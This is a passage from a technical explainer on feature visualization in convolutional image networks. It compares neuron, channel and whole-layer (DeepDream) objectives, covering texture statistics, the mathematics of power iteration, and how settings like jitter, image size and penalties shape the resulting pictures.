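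How much this conflict matters depends on the feature. Fur still looks like fur after a shift of 8 pixels, so most neighbouring neurons can respond strongly to the same patch. With a face, an eye that is in the right position for one neuron's filter may be out of position for the next neuron's.

*Visualize and Paint GAN Activations* (2024) found a similar distinction in networks that generate images. It compared the image produced by switching on one feature at every position of a layer with the image produced by switching it on only on a spaced grid. The two images looked similar for features the paper calls tileable. For a feature that produces eyes, the grid gave many eyes, but switching the feature on everywhere gave one long stretched eye at the top and fur in the rest of the image. This suggests that some features need space around them, but it doesn't test the channel objective, because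 these networks turn features into pixels directly, without gradient ascent.

### From tilings to collages in GoogLeNet

The online appendix to *Feature Visualization* shows channel pictures from nine successive layers of GoogLeNet. The changes from layer to layer roughly match the overlap argument's prediction.

In the first of these layers, 3a, each neuron has a small receptive field and the pictures are tilings of simple textures. The textures in 3b are more complex but still very local. Layer 4a follows a pooling step, and its pictures show parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes. Some pictures in 4b include context, and one channel responds to trees in front of sky and ground. Stacking copies of that scene closely would put the ground of one copy directly above the sky of the next.

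In 4c, channels respond to wheels, palm trees and dogs on leashes, and according to the appendix it often helps to look at the neuron objective instead. Some channels in 4e still respond to complex textures such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower, while others respond to particular animal species. The pictures from 5a are harder to interpret, even though the channels respond to quite specific things, such as candles or traffic lights. The appendix describes most pictures from 5b, the last of the nine layers, as "nonsensical collages".

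Besides overlap, the collages could arise because later channels respond to more varied things. One channel in 4e responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, and according to the appendix, it is doubtful that single units in 5b correspond to meaningful ideas at all. A channel that responds to several unrelated things could produce a collage without any conflict between neighbouring neurons. Comparing each channel picture with a picture of one of its neurons would help to separate the two causes. If the neuron picture showed a clear object, overlap would be the more likely explanation. The appendix gives impressions rather than measurements, so it is better evidence for the general trend than for any exact boundary between layers.

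### Channel means as texture statistics

Two crops of a texture, such as grass or a bed of pebbles, look much the same even when almost every pixel differs. A numerical description of a texture therefore can't depend on where each element is, and averaging a feature map over all its positions discards that information. The channel objective maximizes such an average, which helps explain why its pictures look like textures.

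Texture synthesis shows how much information these averages hold. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) ran a photograph of a texture through a 19-layer VGG network and recorded statistics of its feature maps. They then started from white noise and changed the image by gradient descent until its statistics matched the photograph's. Their main statistic was the Gram matrix, which for each pair of channels multiplies the two activations at every position and adds up the products. Their largest model used about 852,000 numbers. They also tried using only the averages of the feature maps in five layers, which came to 1,024 numbers, and reported that even this produced interesting textures.

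Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Image Quality Assessment*, used the mean of every channel in five layers of the 16-layer network, the same five as in the table above, plus the image's three colour averages. These 1,475 numbers were enough to recreate the appearance of a wide variety of textures from random starting images. The quality of the results fell between that of an older model with 710 hand-designed statistics and that of a Gram-matrix model with about 306,000. The results are for a slightly modified network, in which Ding and colleagues had replaced max pooling with a smoother kind of pooling.

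Texture synthesis sets all 1,475 averages to values measured in a real photograph, while the channel objective pushes one average as high as possible and leaves the rest unconstrained. The result is a texture in the sense that only the channel's average matters, but it is an extreme one and may not resemble any real surface.

A convincing texture depends on what the filters have learned as well as on averaging. Texture synthesis failed when Gatys and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones. When they applied their method to an ordinary photograph, the result kept the local arrangement but lost the global one, and the intact regions grew as they added later layers. Channel pictures have a similar limit, since the objective rewards structure within each receptive field but doesn't directly reward any arrangement of the copies across the image.

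Lu, Zhu and Wu (2015), in *Learning FRAME Models Using CNN Filters*, give the closest parallel to the contrast between neuron and channel objectives. They built two statistical models of images from the rectified activations of a trained network. Both give an image $x$ a score of the form

$$\sum_k\sum_p w_{k,p}\,a_{k,p}(x) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x\rVert^2,$$

where $k$ is the channel, $p$ the position, $\sigma$ a constant they fix in advance, and $w_{k,p}$ a weight they learn from example images. In their model for objects, each position has its own weights. In their model for textures, each channel has the same weight at every position. If only one channel has a nonzero weight, the texture version is the channel objective with a penalty on the image's norm. If only one position of one channel has a nonzero weight, the score is the neuron objective with the same penalty. Lu and colleagues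 combined many channels and sampled images at random in proportion to their probability, instead of searching for the best one, so their images are not feature visualizations. But the choice between shared and separate weights has the same effect in both settings.

The Gram matrix is still commonly used to describe texture, for example in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), but it doesn't measure the same thing as the channel mean. *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (2017) points out that feature maps with quite different means can have the same Gram matrix. A feature map that alternates between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5, and one that is 0.707 everywhere has a mean of 0.707. For a single channel, the Gram matrix records the average squared activation (up to a constant factor),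 which is 0.5 for both maps. Results for Gram matrices therefore don't automatically apply to the channel objective, and the experiments with plain averages are more relevant evidence.

### Global average pooling

Some networks classify images using channel means. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) introduced global average pooling, which replaces each feature map in the last layer with its average. The last layer has one channel for each category, and the averages go straight into the final step that turns scores into probabilities. The score for a category is therefore the same channel mean that the channel objective maximizes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this network had an error rate of 10.41 percent. With a conventional fully connected layer instead of the averaging, the error rate was 11.59 percent, or 10.88 percent with dropout, a standard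 way to reduce overfitting. Discarding position therefore seems to have done no harm on this task.

GoogLeNet has many more channels than Lin and colleagues' design, and combines their averages with learned weights. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, write the score for class $c$ in such a network as

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y),$$

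where $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(x,y)$ and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for the class. Maximizing a class score is then the same as maximizing a weighted mixture of channel objectives. If a channel has a positive weight for "dog", two patches that activate it count for more than one, even if the image then shows parts of two dogs.

The same paper compares averaging each feature map with taking its maximum. An average rises when the network finds every distinctive part of an object, whereas the maximum depends only on the strongest response. Zhou and colleagues trained versions of GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling and measured how well they located objects. With averaging, the top five guesses did not include the correct object and location for 43.0 percent of images, compared with 45.3 percent with the maximum. The difference is small and concerns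 training rather than image generation, but it is in the direction we would expect if averaging rewards extra responses and the maximum doesn't.

Images made to maximize a class score also contain repeats. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* gives the example of the class "beacon". A typical training photograph shows one lighthouse, but the optimized images show many lighthouses or patches of them. So repeats don't prove that an image was made with the channel objective, and they aren't evidence that the training photographs contained repeats.

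Global average pooling gives the channel objective a clear meaning only in the last convolutional layer. In earlier layers, the next filter takes in a small neighbourhood of activations at a time, and their arrangement affects its output. The 16-layer VGG network has no global average pooling, since its fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. In GoogLeNet, the layer just before the pooling is 5b, where the channel pictures are hardest to interpret. The classifier uses the same channel averages that the objective maximizes, but an image can produce a high average without being recognizable to a person. Gatys and colleagues found something similar when they trained a simple classifier on the Gram matrix, which also discards position, of their network's last pooling layer. The classifier's top five predictions included the correct label for 87.7 percent of images, compared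 with 88.6 percent for the full network, even though images synthesized from Gram matrices don't preserve the global structure of objects.

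## What does maximizing a whole layer amplify?

Maximizing a whole layer amplifies the patterns the layer already detects in the starting image. With a neuron or channel objective, the researcher chooses the filter in advance. The layer objective covers every filter at once, and the more active a neuron is, the more it influences the next change to the image. A photograph of clouds and one of leaves can therefore lead to quite different pictures, even with the same network and layer.

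### Enhancing what a photograph already contains

When Mordvintsev and colleagues applied the layer objective to photographs in their 2015 post, maximizing lower layers tended to add strokes and simple ornamental patterns, because these layers respond to edges and their orientations. Maximizing higher layers added complex features or even whole animals and buildings.

The post explains the effect as a feedback loop. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the program makes it look more like one. The units that respond to birds become more active on the next pass, so the program strengthens the resemblance again, and this repeats until a detailed bird appears in the sky.

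The result depended on the input photograph as well as the layer. Horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. However, the post used more than one network, including one trained mostly on images of animals and another trained on MIT's collection of photographs of places. A pagoda on a horizon may therefore reflect the training photographs as much as the shape of the horizon.

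### The published code

Google's DeepDream notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, is short enough to follow line by line. (Caffe is an early deep learning library.) It uses GoogLeNet, and its default target is the output of layer 4c. Each step of gradient ascent does the following:

1. Shift the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels in each direction, so that pixels leaving one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
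2. Run the image forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Copy the layer output into the memory that holds the layer's gradient.
4. Run the backward pass from that layer to the image, which gives a gradient for every pixel.
5. Divide this gradient by its mean absolute value, multiply it by 1.5, and add it to the image.
6. Undo the shift and clip any pixel value that has left the valid range.

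The objective appears only in the third step, where a single line of code uses the activations as their own gradient. The program never computes a score. The next subsection derives why the activations can serve as the gradient.

The division in the fifth step makes the pixels change by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, whether the layer's gradient is large or small. The same step size therefore works for different layers. Ten steps can change the pixels by at most 15 on average.

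The notebook takes ten steps at each of four image sizes, or "octaves", each 1.4 times as wide as the one before. Its example photograph, of the sky, is 1,024 pixels wide, so the program works at widths of about 373, 522, 731 and then 1,024 pixels. After each size, it subtracts the photograph from the result to isolate the added detail. It then enlarges this detail and adds it to the next larger copy of the photograph, so the photograph itself stays sharp.

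With octaves, maximizing one layer can produce the same kind of pattern at several sizes. An eye 50 pixels wide in the smallest copy of the image becomes about 137 pixels wide in the finished picture. The size of an animal in a DeepDream picture is therefore a poor guide to the layer's receptive fields.

The layer itself responds differently to different image sizes. *Deep Dream* (fchollet, 2016), a version for the Keras library, prints the score at every step. In its sample run, the score rose from 0.45 to 5.69 at the smallest size, then started again from 1.11 after the program enlarged the image by a factor of 1.4. Enlargement also blurs the added patterns, so size may not account for the whole drop.

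### Why the push is proportional to the activation

Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$, where $i$ runs over the whole layer, and take half the sum of squares as the objective:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i^2,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial a_i} = a_i,\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial x} = \sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x}.$$

The middle equation explains the copying step, since the gradient with respect to each activation is that activation. In the last equation, $\partial a_i/\partial x$ is the change that the neuron objective would make for neuron $i$. The layer objective adds up these changes for all neurons and weights each one by the neuron's current activation. (For the channel objective, the weights are equal within one channel and zero everywhere else.)

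The notebook describes its objective as the L2 norm of the layer, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The gradient of the norm points in the same direction as the gradient of the sum of squares and differs only in length. The program rescales the gradient, so the norm, the sum of squares and half that sum all produce the same picture.

For example, suppose a layer has three orthonormal filters. Each has length 1, and adding a copy of one filter to the image does not change the other two neurons' activations. A photograph gives the first neuron an activation of 3 and the second an activation of 1. The third neuron's total is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. A step of size 0.1 adds 0.3 of the first filter and 0.1 of the second, so the activations become 3.3, 1.1 and 0. After 20 steps they are about 20.2, 6.7 and 0.

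The first neuron gains more than the second in absolute terms but stays exactly three times as active. The silent neuron gets no push. With these filters, the squared objective preserves the proportions between the activations that the photograph produced.

The ReLU also makes the outcome sensitive to faint resemblances. If a cloud gives a bird-detecting neuron a total of 0.1, that neuron joins the feedback loop and the bird can grow. If a slightly different cloud gives it −0.1, the neuron contributes nothing. It can still become active later if changes made for other neurons happen to raise its total, since the filters in trained networks overlap. (A program that squares the totals before the ReLU behaves differently, because it pushes a negative total further below zero.)

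A similar method rules out such late arrivals. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, describe what they call caricaturization, which exaggerates the patterns that a layer detects in an image. They record the photograph's activations $a_i(x_0)$, set any negative ones to zero, and use them as fixed weights. Apart from regularization, the program then maximizes

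$$\sum_i \max\big(0,\,a_i(x_0)\big)\; a_i(x).$$

The first step of caricaturization is the same as in DeepDream, up to scaling. After that, DeepDream updates its weights as the image changes, while caricaturization keeps the original ones and so never directly increases the activation of a neuron that was inactive in the photograph. A caricature is therefore better evidence of what the layer detected in that photograph, because a DeepDream picture can drift towards features that the photograph didn't activate.

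### Power iteration

With orthonormal filters, the layer amplifies all the patterns it detects equally. Real layers amplify some patterns more than others, and over many steps this can outweigh the proportions in the photograph. The effect is easiest to see in a linear layer, with no ReLU or bias. Let $A$ be the matrix that turns the pixels into activations, so that $a = Ax$. The gradient of half the sum of squares is $A^{\mathsf T}Ax$, and a step of size $\eta$ gives

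$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,A^{\mathsf T}A\,x_t = (I + \eta\,A^{\mathsf T}A)\,x_t.$$

Every step multiplies the image by the same matrix. Repeating this and rescaling the image to a fixed norm each time is called power iteration, a standard way to find the direction that a matrix stretches most. Here that direction is the top singular vector of $A$, the image that produces the largest layer output for its norm.

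Suppose a layer detects two unrelated patterns, $u$ and $v$, with a filter of length 2 for $u$ and a filter of length 1 for $v$. The photograph contains 1 unit of $u$ and 3 units of $v$. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies the amount of $u$ by 1.4 and the amount of $v$ by 1.1.

| Steps | Amount of $u$ | Amount of $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 28.9 | 7.8 |
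| 20 | 837 | 20.2 |

The photograph starts with three times as much $v$ as $u$, but $u$ overtakes $v$ at the fifth step. Any photograph that contains some $u$ would eventually have more $u$ than $v$.

Several similar filters can give a pattern this advantage even if none of them has large weights. Four identical filters of length 1 amplify $u$ exactly as much as one filter of length 2. If a network has many channels for parts of dogs, the layer objective could therefore favour dogs, even if no single channel responds to them unusually strongly.

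Shared weights also affect which pattern is amplified most. For a row of pixels that wraps around and an edge filter with weights −1 and +1, $A^{\mathsf T}A$ doubles each pixel's value and subtracts its two neighbours' values. This multiplies the row +1, −1, +1, −1 by 4 and the row +1, +1, −1, −1 by 2, and turns a uniform row into zeros. Repeated steps therefore amplify the finest possible stripes most, across the whole row. This may be another reason unregularized ascent tends to produce high-frequency patterns.

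DeepDream differs from power iteration because its published code rescales the gradient instead of the image. As the image's contrast grows, each fixed-length step changes the image by a smaller fraction. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the ratio between the two patterns would eventually grow only as about $t^{3/4}$, where $t$ is the number of steps, instead of exponentially. Clipping the pixel values limits this growth further.

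The second difference is the ReLU, which removes inactive neurons from the calculation. The matrix then has rows only for the active neurons, so which rows remain depends on the photograph. The steps resemble power iteration only while the same neurons stay active. The photograph can therefore have a lasting effect on the result, whereas in a linear layer its influence would fade.

The linear model only partly fits fchollet's sample run. In a linear layer, steps of fixed length should raise the sum of squares by more each time. At the smallest image size, the gain per step grew from 0.18 to 0.34 but fell to 0.22 by the last step, even though the code does not clip the image during the ascent. The gradient probably changes direction as neurons switch on and off, so that later steps partly undo earlier ones.

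### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used power iteration directly to calculate the patterns that layers amplify most. For each photograph, they approximated a layer by its Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel. They stacked the Jacobians for 64 photographs and looked for a single small change to the pixels that would most alter the layer's output across all 64.

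With ordinary Euclidean norms, their method is the power iteration derived above. In their main experiments, they limited how much any one pixel could change and measured the change in the layer with a norm that gives extra weight to the largest differences. Because of the pixel limit, the algorithm keeps only the sign of each pixel's value, so the pattern appears at full contrast everywhere.

Khrulkov and Oseledets computed such patterns for layers of two VGG networks and ResNet-50. Several resembled the picture that *Feature Visualization* gives for an edge-detecting layer of GoogLeNet. They judged the resemblance by eye, but it fits the derivation, which also predicts repeated edges for early layers.

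The work aimed to fool image classifiers. For the 19-layer VGG network, the most effective pattern changed each pixel by at most 10 out of 255 and altered the predicted class of about 60 percent of 50,000 test images. The pattern that a layer amplifies most can therefore be a texture that strongly affects the network without resembling any object. DeepDream pictures can look very different from these patterns, partly because DeepDream changes one photograph over many steps, while Khrulkov and Oseledets looked for one small change that works for many photographs.

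### Squares or plain averages

Google archived the original repository in December 2023. Versions for newer libraries are available, but they do not all maximize the same quantity. *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow* (izgzhen, 2018), a notebook, squares the activations, as the original does. The tutorial on TensorFlow's website takes their mean without squaring them. The Keras example squares them, but combines four layers and leaves out the outermost two rows and columns of each feature map to avoid border effects.

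| Program | Default or example layers | Quantity to maximize | Image sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* | GoogLeNet, 4c | Sum of squares | 4, ratio 1.4 |
| izgzhen | GoogLeNet, mixed4c | Mean of squares | 4, ratio 1.4 |
| fchollet | Inception V3, mixed4 to mixed7 | Weighted sum of squares, divided by layer size | 3, ratio 1.4 |
| TensorFlow | Inception V3, mixed3 and mixed5 | Mean activation of each layer, added together | 5, ratio 1.3 |

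The plain mean pushes every active neuron equally. If the neurons in the earlier example start at 3 and 1 and each step adds 0.1 to both, their activations after 20 steps are 5 and 3, and the ratio between them has fallen from 3 to about 1.7. The plain mean therefore reduces relative differences between active neurons that the squared objective would preserve.

Suppose a limit on the image's norm means the squares of the two activations can add up to at most 10. The squared objective reaches 10 with activations of 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 3.16 and 0, so the starting image determines which combination results. The plain sum is 4 for activations of 3 and 1, and reaches its maximum of about 4.5 when both are about 2.2. Maximizing it therefore leads to the even mixture whatever the photograph contains.

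The plain mean also depends more on the ReLU than the squared objective does, because without the ReLU, positive and negative totals can cancel, as they do for a single channel, while their squares can't. With the ReLU, the photograph still influences the result under the plain mean, because it determines which neurons are active and can receive a gradient.

Higher powers would exaggerate differences. If the objective were a third of the sum of cubes, the weights would be the squared activations, 9 and 1, and one step would give 3.9 and 1.1. The ratio would rise from 3 to about 3.5. Khrulkov and Oseledets observed a related effect. They varied the exponent in their measure of the layer's response from 1 to 5, and higher exponents gave clearer edge-like patterns. Their measure applies to changes in activations, not the activations themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about DeepDream.

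Comparing the tutorials' pictures can't show how much squaring matters in practice, because the tutorials also use different layers, image sizes and starting photographs (a labrador in TensorFlow's, the sky in fchollet's). A fair test would run both objectives on the same photograph and keep all other settings the same.

### What people mean by DeepDream

The name "DeepDream" can refer to the layer objective, to the whole program with its photograph and octaves, or to almost any picture made by gradient ascent. *Feature Visualization* uses it for the objective, and izgzhen's notebook uses it for the program. The notebook runs the same function twice from a photograph, using the same octaves, first to maximize the squared activations of an entire layer and then to maximize a single channel, number 139 of another layer.

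Other works use "deep dream" for targets other than a whole layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that people sometimes use the term for activation maximization of a single component. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017) describes the method mainly in that sense and mentions the whole-layer version only in a footnote. In *Deep Learning with Parametric Lenses* (2024), "deep dreaming" often means maximizing the activation of one class. *DeepMag* (2018) keeps the original definition but adds that the same idea works for a neuron, a channel or a class.

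A picture that keeps the original photograph's composition but is full of dogs' eyes could therefore come from any of these objectives. The composition comes from the photograph, and the range of sizes comes from the octaves. A reader can attribute the remaining features to a layer only if they know that the program maximized a layer, and which one.

### How long the photograph matters

The Caffe notebook also includes a loop that zooms in slightly on each finished picture and feeds it back into the program. According to the notebook, the original photograph eventually becomes irrelevant, and random noise works equally well as a starting point. Some patterns appear more often than others, which the notebook describes as a sign of "basins of attraction", patterns that many different starting images lead to.

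The zoom alone removes most of the photograph. Each round keeps only the central 95 percent of the image's width and height, so by the last of the 100 pictures, the frame covers only about 6 of the original 1,024 pixels in width. The loop shows that the process can keep producing new patterns without the photograph. Although this looks like power iteration, where the most strongly amplified pattern eventually dominates, it does not establish that feedback would erase a photograph that stayed in the frame.

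To distinguish the layer's effect from the photograph's, one could maximize the same layer starting from several unrelated photographs and from random noise, without zooming, and compare the results. Features that appear in all of them would be better evidence about the layer than features that appear in only one.

### What a layer picture is evidence of

Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that the techniques in their post help to check what a network has learned in training, and that the layer objective gives a qualitative sense of how abstract a layer's features are. An experiment by Aguirre-Velez, Arciniega-Nevárez and Dolores Cuenca (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Modification of Images*, illustrates this. They ran DeepDream on a photograph of the Aztec sun stone, a round carved monument, using one layer of Inception V3 at a time. The earliest layers they selected produced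 regions of colour, later ones produced lines and squares, and still later ones produced spheres, then animal eyes and snakeskin.

This sequence supports the general progression from simple to complex features. Aguirre-Velez and colleagues go further and conclude that one layer learned the concept of a sphere. That is hard to judge from this photograph, because the stone is round, covered with rings, and has a carved face at its centre. The spheres and eyes could be exaggerations of shapes already in the image. Running the same layer on a photograph without round shapes would be a simple check.

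Layer pictures also hint at the training data. In *How Alexander Mordvintsev Excavated the Computer's Hidden Layers*, the historian of science Arthur I. Miller describes the first picture Mordvintsev made with the method, in May 2015. Mordvintsev started from a photograph of a cat, and in the result the cat had extra pairs of eyes on its head and haunches, and dog-like features. Miller finds this unsurprising because the network had learned from ImageNet, whose categories include 118 dog breeds. When Mordvintsev and colleagues started from noise and used a network trained on images of places, they got buildings and landscapes, which cannot have come from a starting photograph.

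Dogs in a picture are only weak evidence of how many dogs were in the training data, because the layer objective favours whatever the active channels amplify, and this need not match how often objects appear in the training photographs. *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* also includes an option to use a second image as a guide. At each position, the program finds the place in the guide whose activations best match the current ones, and pushes the image towards those activations instead. With a guide picture of flowers, the same network produces different features without retraining.

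A layer picture cannot show what any individual channel detects, because different sets of channels can give the same squared objective. Suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 1 at some position. If we replace them with two new channels, one equal to the sum of the old activations divided by $\sqrt 2$ and the other to their difference divided by $\sqrt 2$, the new activations are about 2.83 and 1.41, and their squares still add up to 10. The new channels respond to different things than the old ones, but the sum of squares is unchanged for every image. The objective and its gradient are therefore unchanged too, and gradient ascent produces the same picture.

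The same is true for any rotation of the channels, meaning any mixing that preserves the sum of squares. A layer picture therefore cannot show whether a dog's face came from one channel for dogs' faces or from small contributions by hundreds of channels. In the announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan similarly distinguish DeepDream, which shows what is "interesting to the network", from their later work on what individual neurons do.

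## How much of the difference comes from other settings?

Two published pictures made with different objectives usually also differ in image size, number of steps and regularization. These settings can change a picture considerably even when the objective stays the same. A Lucid notebook maximizes channel 452 of layer mixed4b in GoogLeNet in four ways: without constraints, with penalties on noise, with random transformations, and with a different way of storing the image. According to *Feature Visualization*, which the notebook partly reproduces, tuning the step size does not remove the noise of unconstrained ascent, and penalties on noise also suppress real edges.

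For comparing objectives, the most important settings are those that affect a neuron and a channel differently. Several common ones do.

### The recipe in *Feature Visualization*

Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from 2,560 steps of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient ascent, with a learning rate (step size) of 0.05. At each step, the program transforms the image in this order:

1. Add 16 pixels of padding, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
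2. Shift the image at random by up to 16 pixels, which is known as jitter.
3. Rescale it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees, up to 5 either way.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The program adjusts waves instead of pixels, and these waves are called a Fourier basis. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, while the strengths of different waves are largely independent. The program scales the waves to have equal energy and also mixes the three colours to remove the correlations between them, which gives the "decorrelated" basis.

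Changing the basis doesn't change which images are maxima, but it can change which maximum the optimizer reaches. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new basis only speeds up the ascent or also regularizes the image. Ordinary gradient ascent may just be slow, since its results keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially. But the new basis also seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when every other regularizer is off.

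### Image size

Convolutional layers accept images of any size, and a larger image simply gives a larger feature map. For a neuron objective, the extra pixels lie outside the receptive field and add only empty surroundings. For a channel objective, they add neurons and room for more copies. With the effective widths that Xiang and colleagues measured in the VGG network, the number of separate copies that fit is:

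| Image width (pixels) | conv3_3 | conv4_3 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 128 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| 224 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
| 512 | 400 | 81 | 16 |

In a 64-pixel image, a conv5_3 channel has 4 × 4 = 16 neurons, and each one's effective receptive field is wider than the image. They all respond to much the same pixels at slightly different offsets. The image has no room for full-size repeats, so the channel picture could look like a neuron picture. The Lucid notebook uses images of this size, so its pictures are a poor guide to how strongly a deep channel tiles.

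Changing the image size also helps tell the objectives apart. Doubling the width and height should roughly quadruple the number of repeats in a channel picture, while a neuron picture should still contain one pattern.

### Steps and the optimizer

The number of optimization steps varies widely. Lucent uses 512 by default, and the Lucid notebook saves its images after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps. After a short run, a channel picture may show copies of the pattern only where the starting noise happened to activate neurons more strongly, and a neuron picture may show only the most influential part of its pattern.

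The optimizer affects how quickly the weaker parts catch up. Plain gradient ascent changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. Adam divides each pixel's gradient by the typical size of that pixel's recent gradients, so a pixel with a weak but steady gradient moves as fast as one with a strong gradient. In the earlier seven-pixel example, plain ascent changes the centre pixel seven times as much as the end pixels. Adam with a learning rate of 0.1 changes all seven by 0.1 per step, so the pattern reaches the edge of the theoretical receptive field at full contrast.

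Fu compared three optimizers on a neuron in the second layer of AlexNet. Adam produced an attractive picture, but it was too noisy and emphasized parts of the image that weren't particularly important, as the calculation predicts. Fu chose plain gradient ascent instead. The argument applies to programs that adjust pixels directly. When Adam adjusts waves, as in *Feature Visualization*, it evens out the waves rather than the pixels.

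### Silent units

A neuron whose total input is negative has no gradient after the ReLU. A neuron objective therefore stalls immediately if its neuron is inactive, while a channel objective stalls only if all its neurons are. If random noise activates each neuron independently with a probability of 5 percent, a neuron run fails to start 95 percent of the time, and a channel run with 196 neurons fails about once in 23,000 attempts. Real neurons are not independent because they share input pixels, so the gap is smaller. If the program starts from a blank image, the channel objective has almost no advantage, because all the channel's neurons away from the border receive the same input.

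Lucid and Fu avoid the problem by maximizing the total before the ReLU. This is harmless for a single neuron, because raising a positive total raises the ReLU's output by the same amount. But it changes the objective for a channel, as the example of eyes and noses showed.

Lucid also has a way to restart silent units, and the PyTorch library visual reimplements it. For the first 16 iterations, the program checks whether any gradient gets through each ReLU layer in the ordinary way. If none does, it also passes the gradient back to neurons with negative totals, except where this would push a total even lower. The ordinary ReLUs then return, so the trick changes where the ascent starts but not its objective.

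Kobayashi and Shouno (2020), in *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, found 13 channels in the first pooling layer of ResNet34, an image classifier, that output zero for every image in their validation set. Without a trick of this kind, gradient ascent on the output of such a channel could not start from any of those images.

### Sum, mean and penalties

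A channel's sum and its mean differ by a constant factor, which matters little by itself. With plain gradient ascent, changing the learning rate corrects for it, and Adam cancels it automatically.

A penalty makes the factor matter. Take a linear neuron with filter $w$ and subtract a penalty $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$ on the size of the image. The best image is then

$$x = \frac{w}{2\lambda}.$$

Suppose the objective is now the mean of a channel with $N$ positions, and each copy of the pattern activates only the neuron directly over it. Each copy raises the mean by $1/N$ of that neuron's activation but adds as much to the penalty as before, so the best copy is $w/(2\lambda N)$. With 196 positions, each copy has 1/196 of the contrast of the single neuron's pattern. If the objective is the sum instead, the contrast is equal. In real networks, the difference between the mean and the single neuron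 is smaller, because one copy usually activates several neurons.

Comparing a neuron with a channel mean under the same penalty therefore also compares two effective penalty strengths. The Lucid notebook penalizes deviations from mid-grey with a weight of 0.05, differences between neighbouring pixels with 0.25, and anything that blurring would remove with 1. Its 64-pixel-wide image gives 16 positions in mixed4b. If the channel objective is a mean, as in Lucent, switching to a sum would have the same effect as dividing all three weights by 16.

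*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) maximizes the average of a feature map with 64 × 64 = 4,096 positions, using images 128 pixels wide. It applies two penalties, each with a weight of 0.0001, and one is there to produce dark backgrounds. The darkness around the patterns therefore comes from the program's settings. The same weights would have a very different effect if the objective were a sum instead of an average.

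### Jitter and the neuron objective

Random shifts barely affect a channel objective. A pattern that moves away from one neuron moves towards another with the same filter, and only the copies near the border are lost. A neuron objective has a fixed position, so a shift puts a different part of the image in its receptive field. By equivariance, this is roughly the same as keeping the image still and choosing a different neuron nearby. Over many steps, the program therefore maximizes approximately

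$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\delta\in D} a(S_\delta\,x),$$

where $D$ is the set of possible shifts and $S_\delta$ shifts the image by $\delta$. This is close to a channel objective restricted to a small window. The image has to activate the neuron at several offsets, which favours textures and other patterns that tolerate a shift.

An example with a row of four pixels shows how large this effect can be. The neuron subtracts the second pixel from the third and applies a ReLU. The program shifts the row one pixel left or right, or leaves it in place. Both rows below have a norm of about 7.1.

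| Row | Shifted right | Not shifted | Shifted left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −5, 5, 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| −3.5, 3.5, −3.5, 3.5 | 7.1 | 0 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

The single edge is the best image without jitter. Jitter makes the row with two rising edges score higher, although the neuron doesn't activate on that row unless the program shifts it. The example is extreme because the shift is as large as the spacing between the filter's pixels.

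*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) reports a similar problem in a trained network. The study compared how strongly centre neurons respond to their own optimized images and to others, so it needed accurate activations. With high jitter, the finished image did not reliably activate the centre neuron strongly. Longon therefore used no jitter in the two earliest blocks studied, shifts of up to 4 pixels in some intermediate layers, and the usual 16 in the rest, and accepted that some images would be harder to interpret. This confirms that jitter can work against the neuron objective. The explanation in terms of a window of neighbours is an inference that Longon did not test.

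By the same inference, jitter should matter most in early layers. Lucent's manual defines jitter as a shift in either direction, so the two shifts in the *Feature Visualization* recipe can total 24 pixels each way. The table converts this range into positions on the VGG network's feature map and compares it with the window needed for two copies that don't overlap.

| Layer | Stride (pixels) | Positions covered by jitter | Positions needed for two copies |
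|---|---|---|---|
| conv3_3 | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| conv4_3 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| conv5_3 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

In conv3_3, a neuron objective with this much jitter could produce a small patch of repeats. In conv5_3, the window is too narrow for separate copies, so jitter more likely produces a slightly blurred or more shift-tolerant object. When two random shifts are added, large totals are rarer than small ones, so the table somewhat overstates the window's width.

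### A comparison on ResNet34

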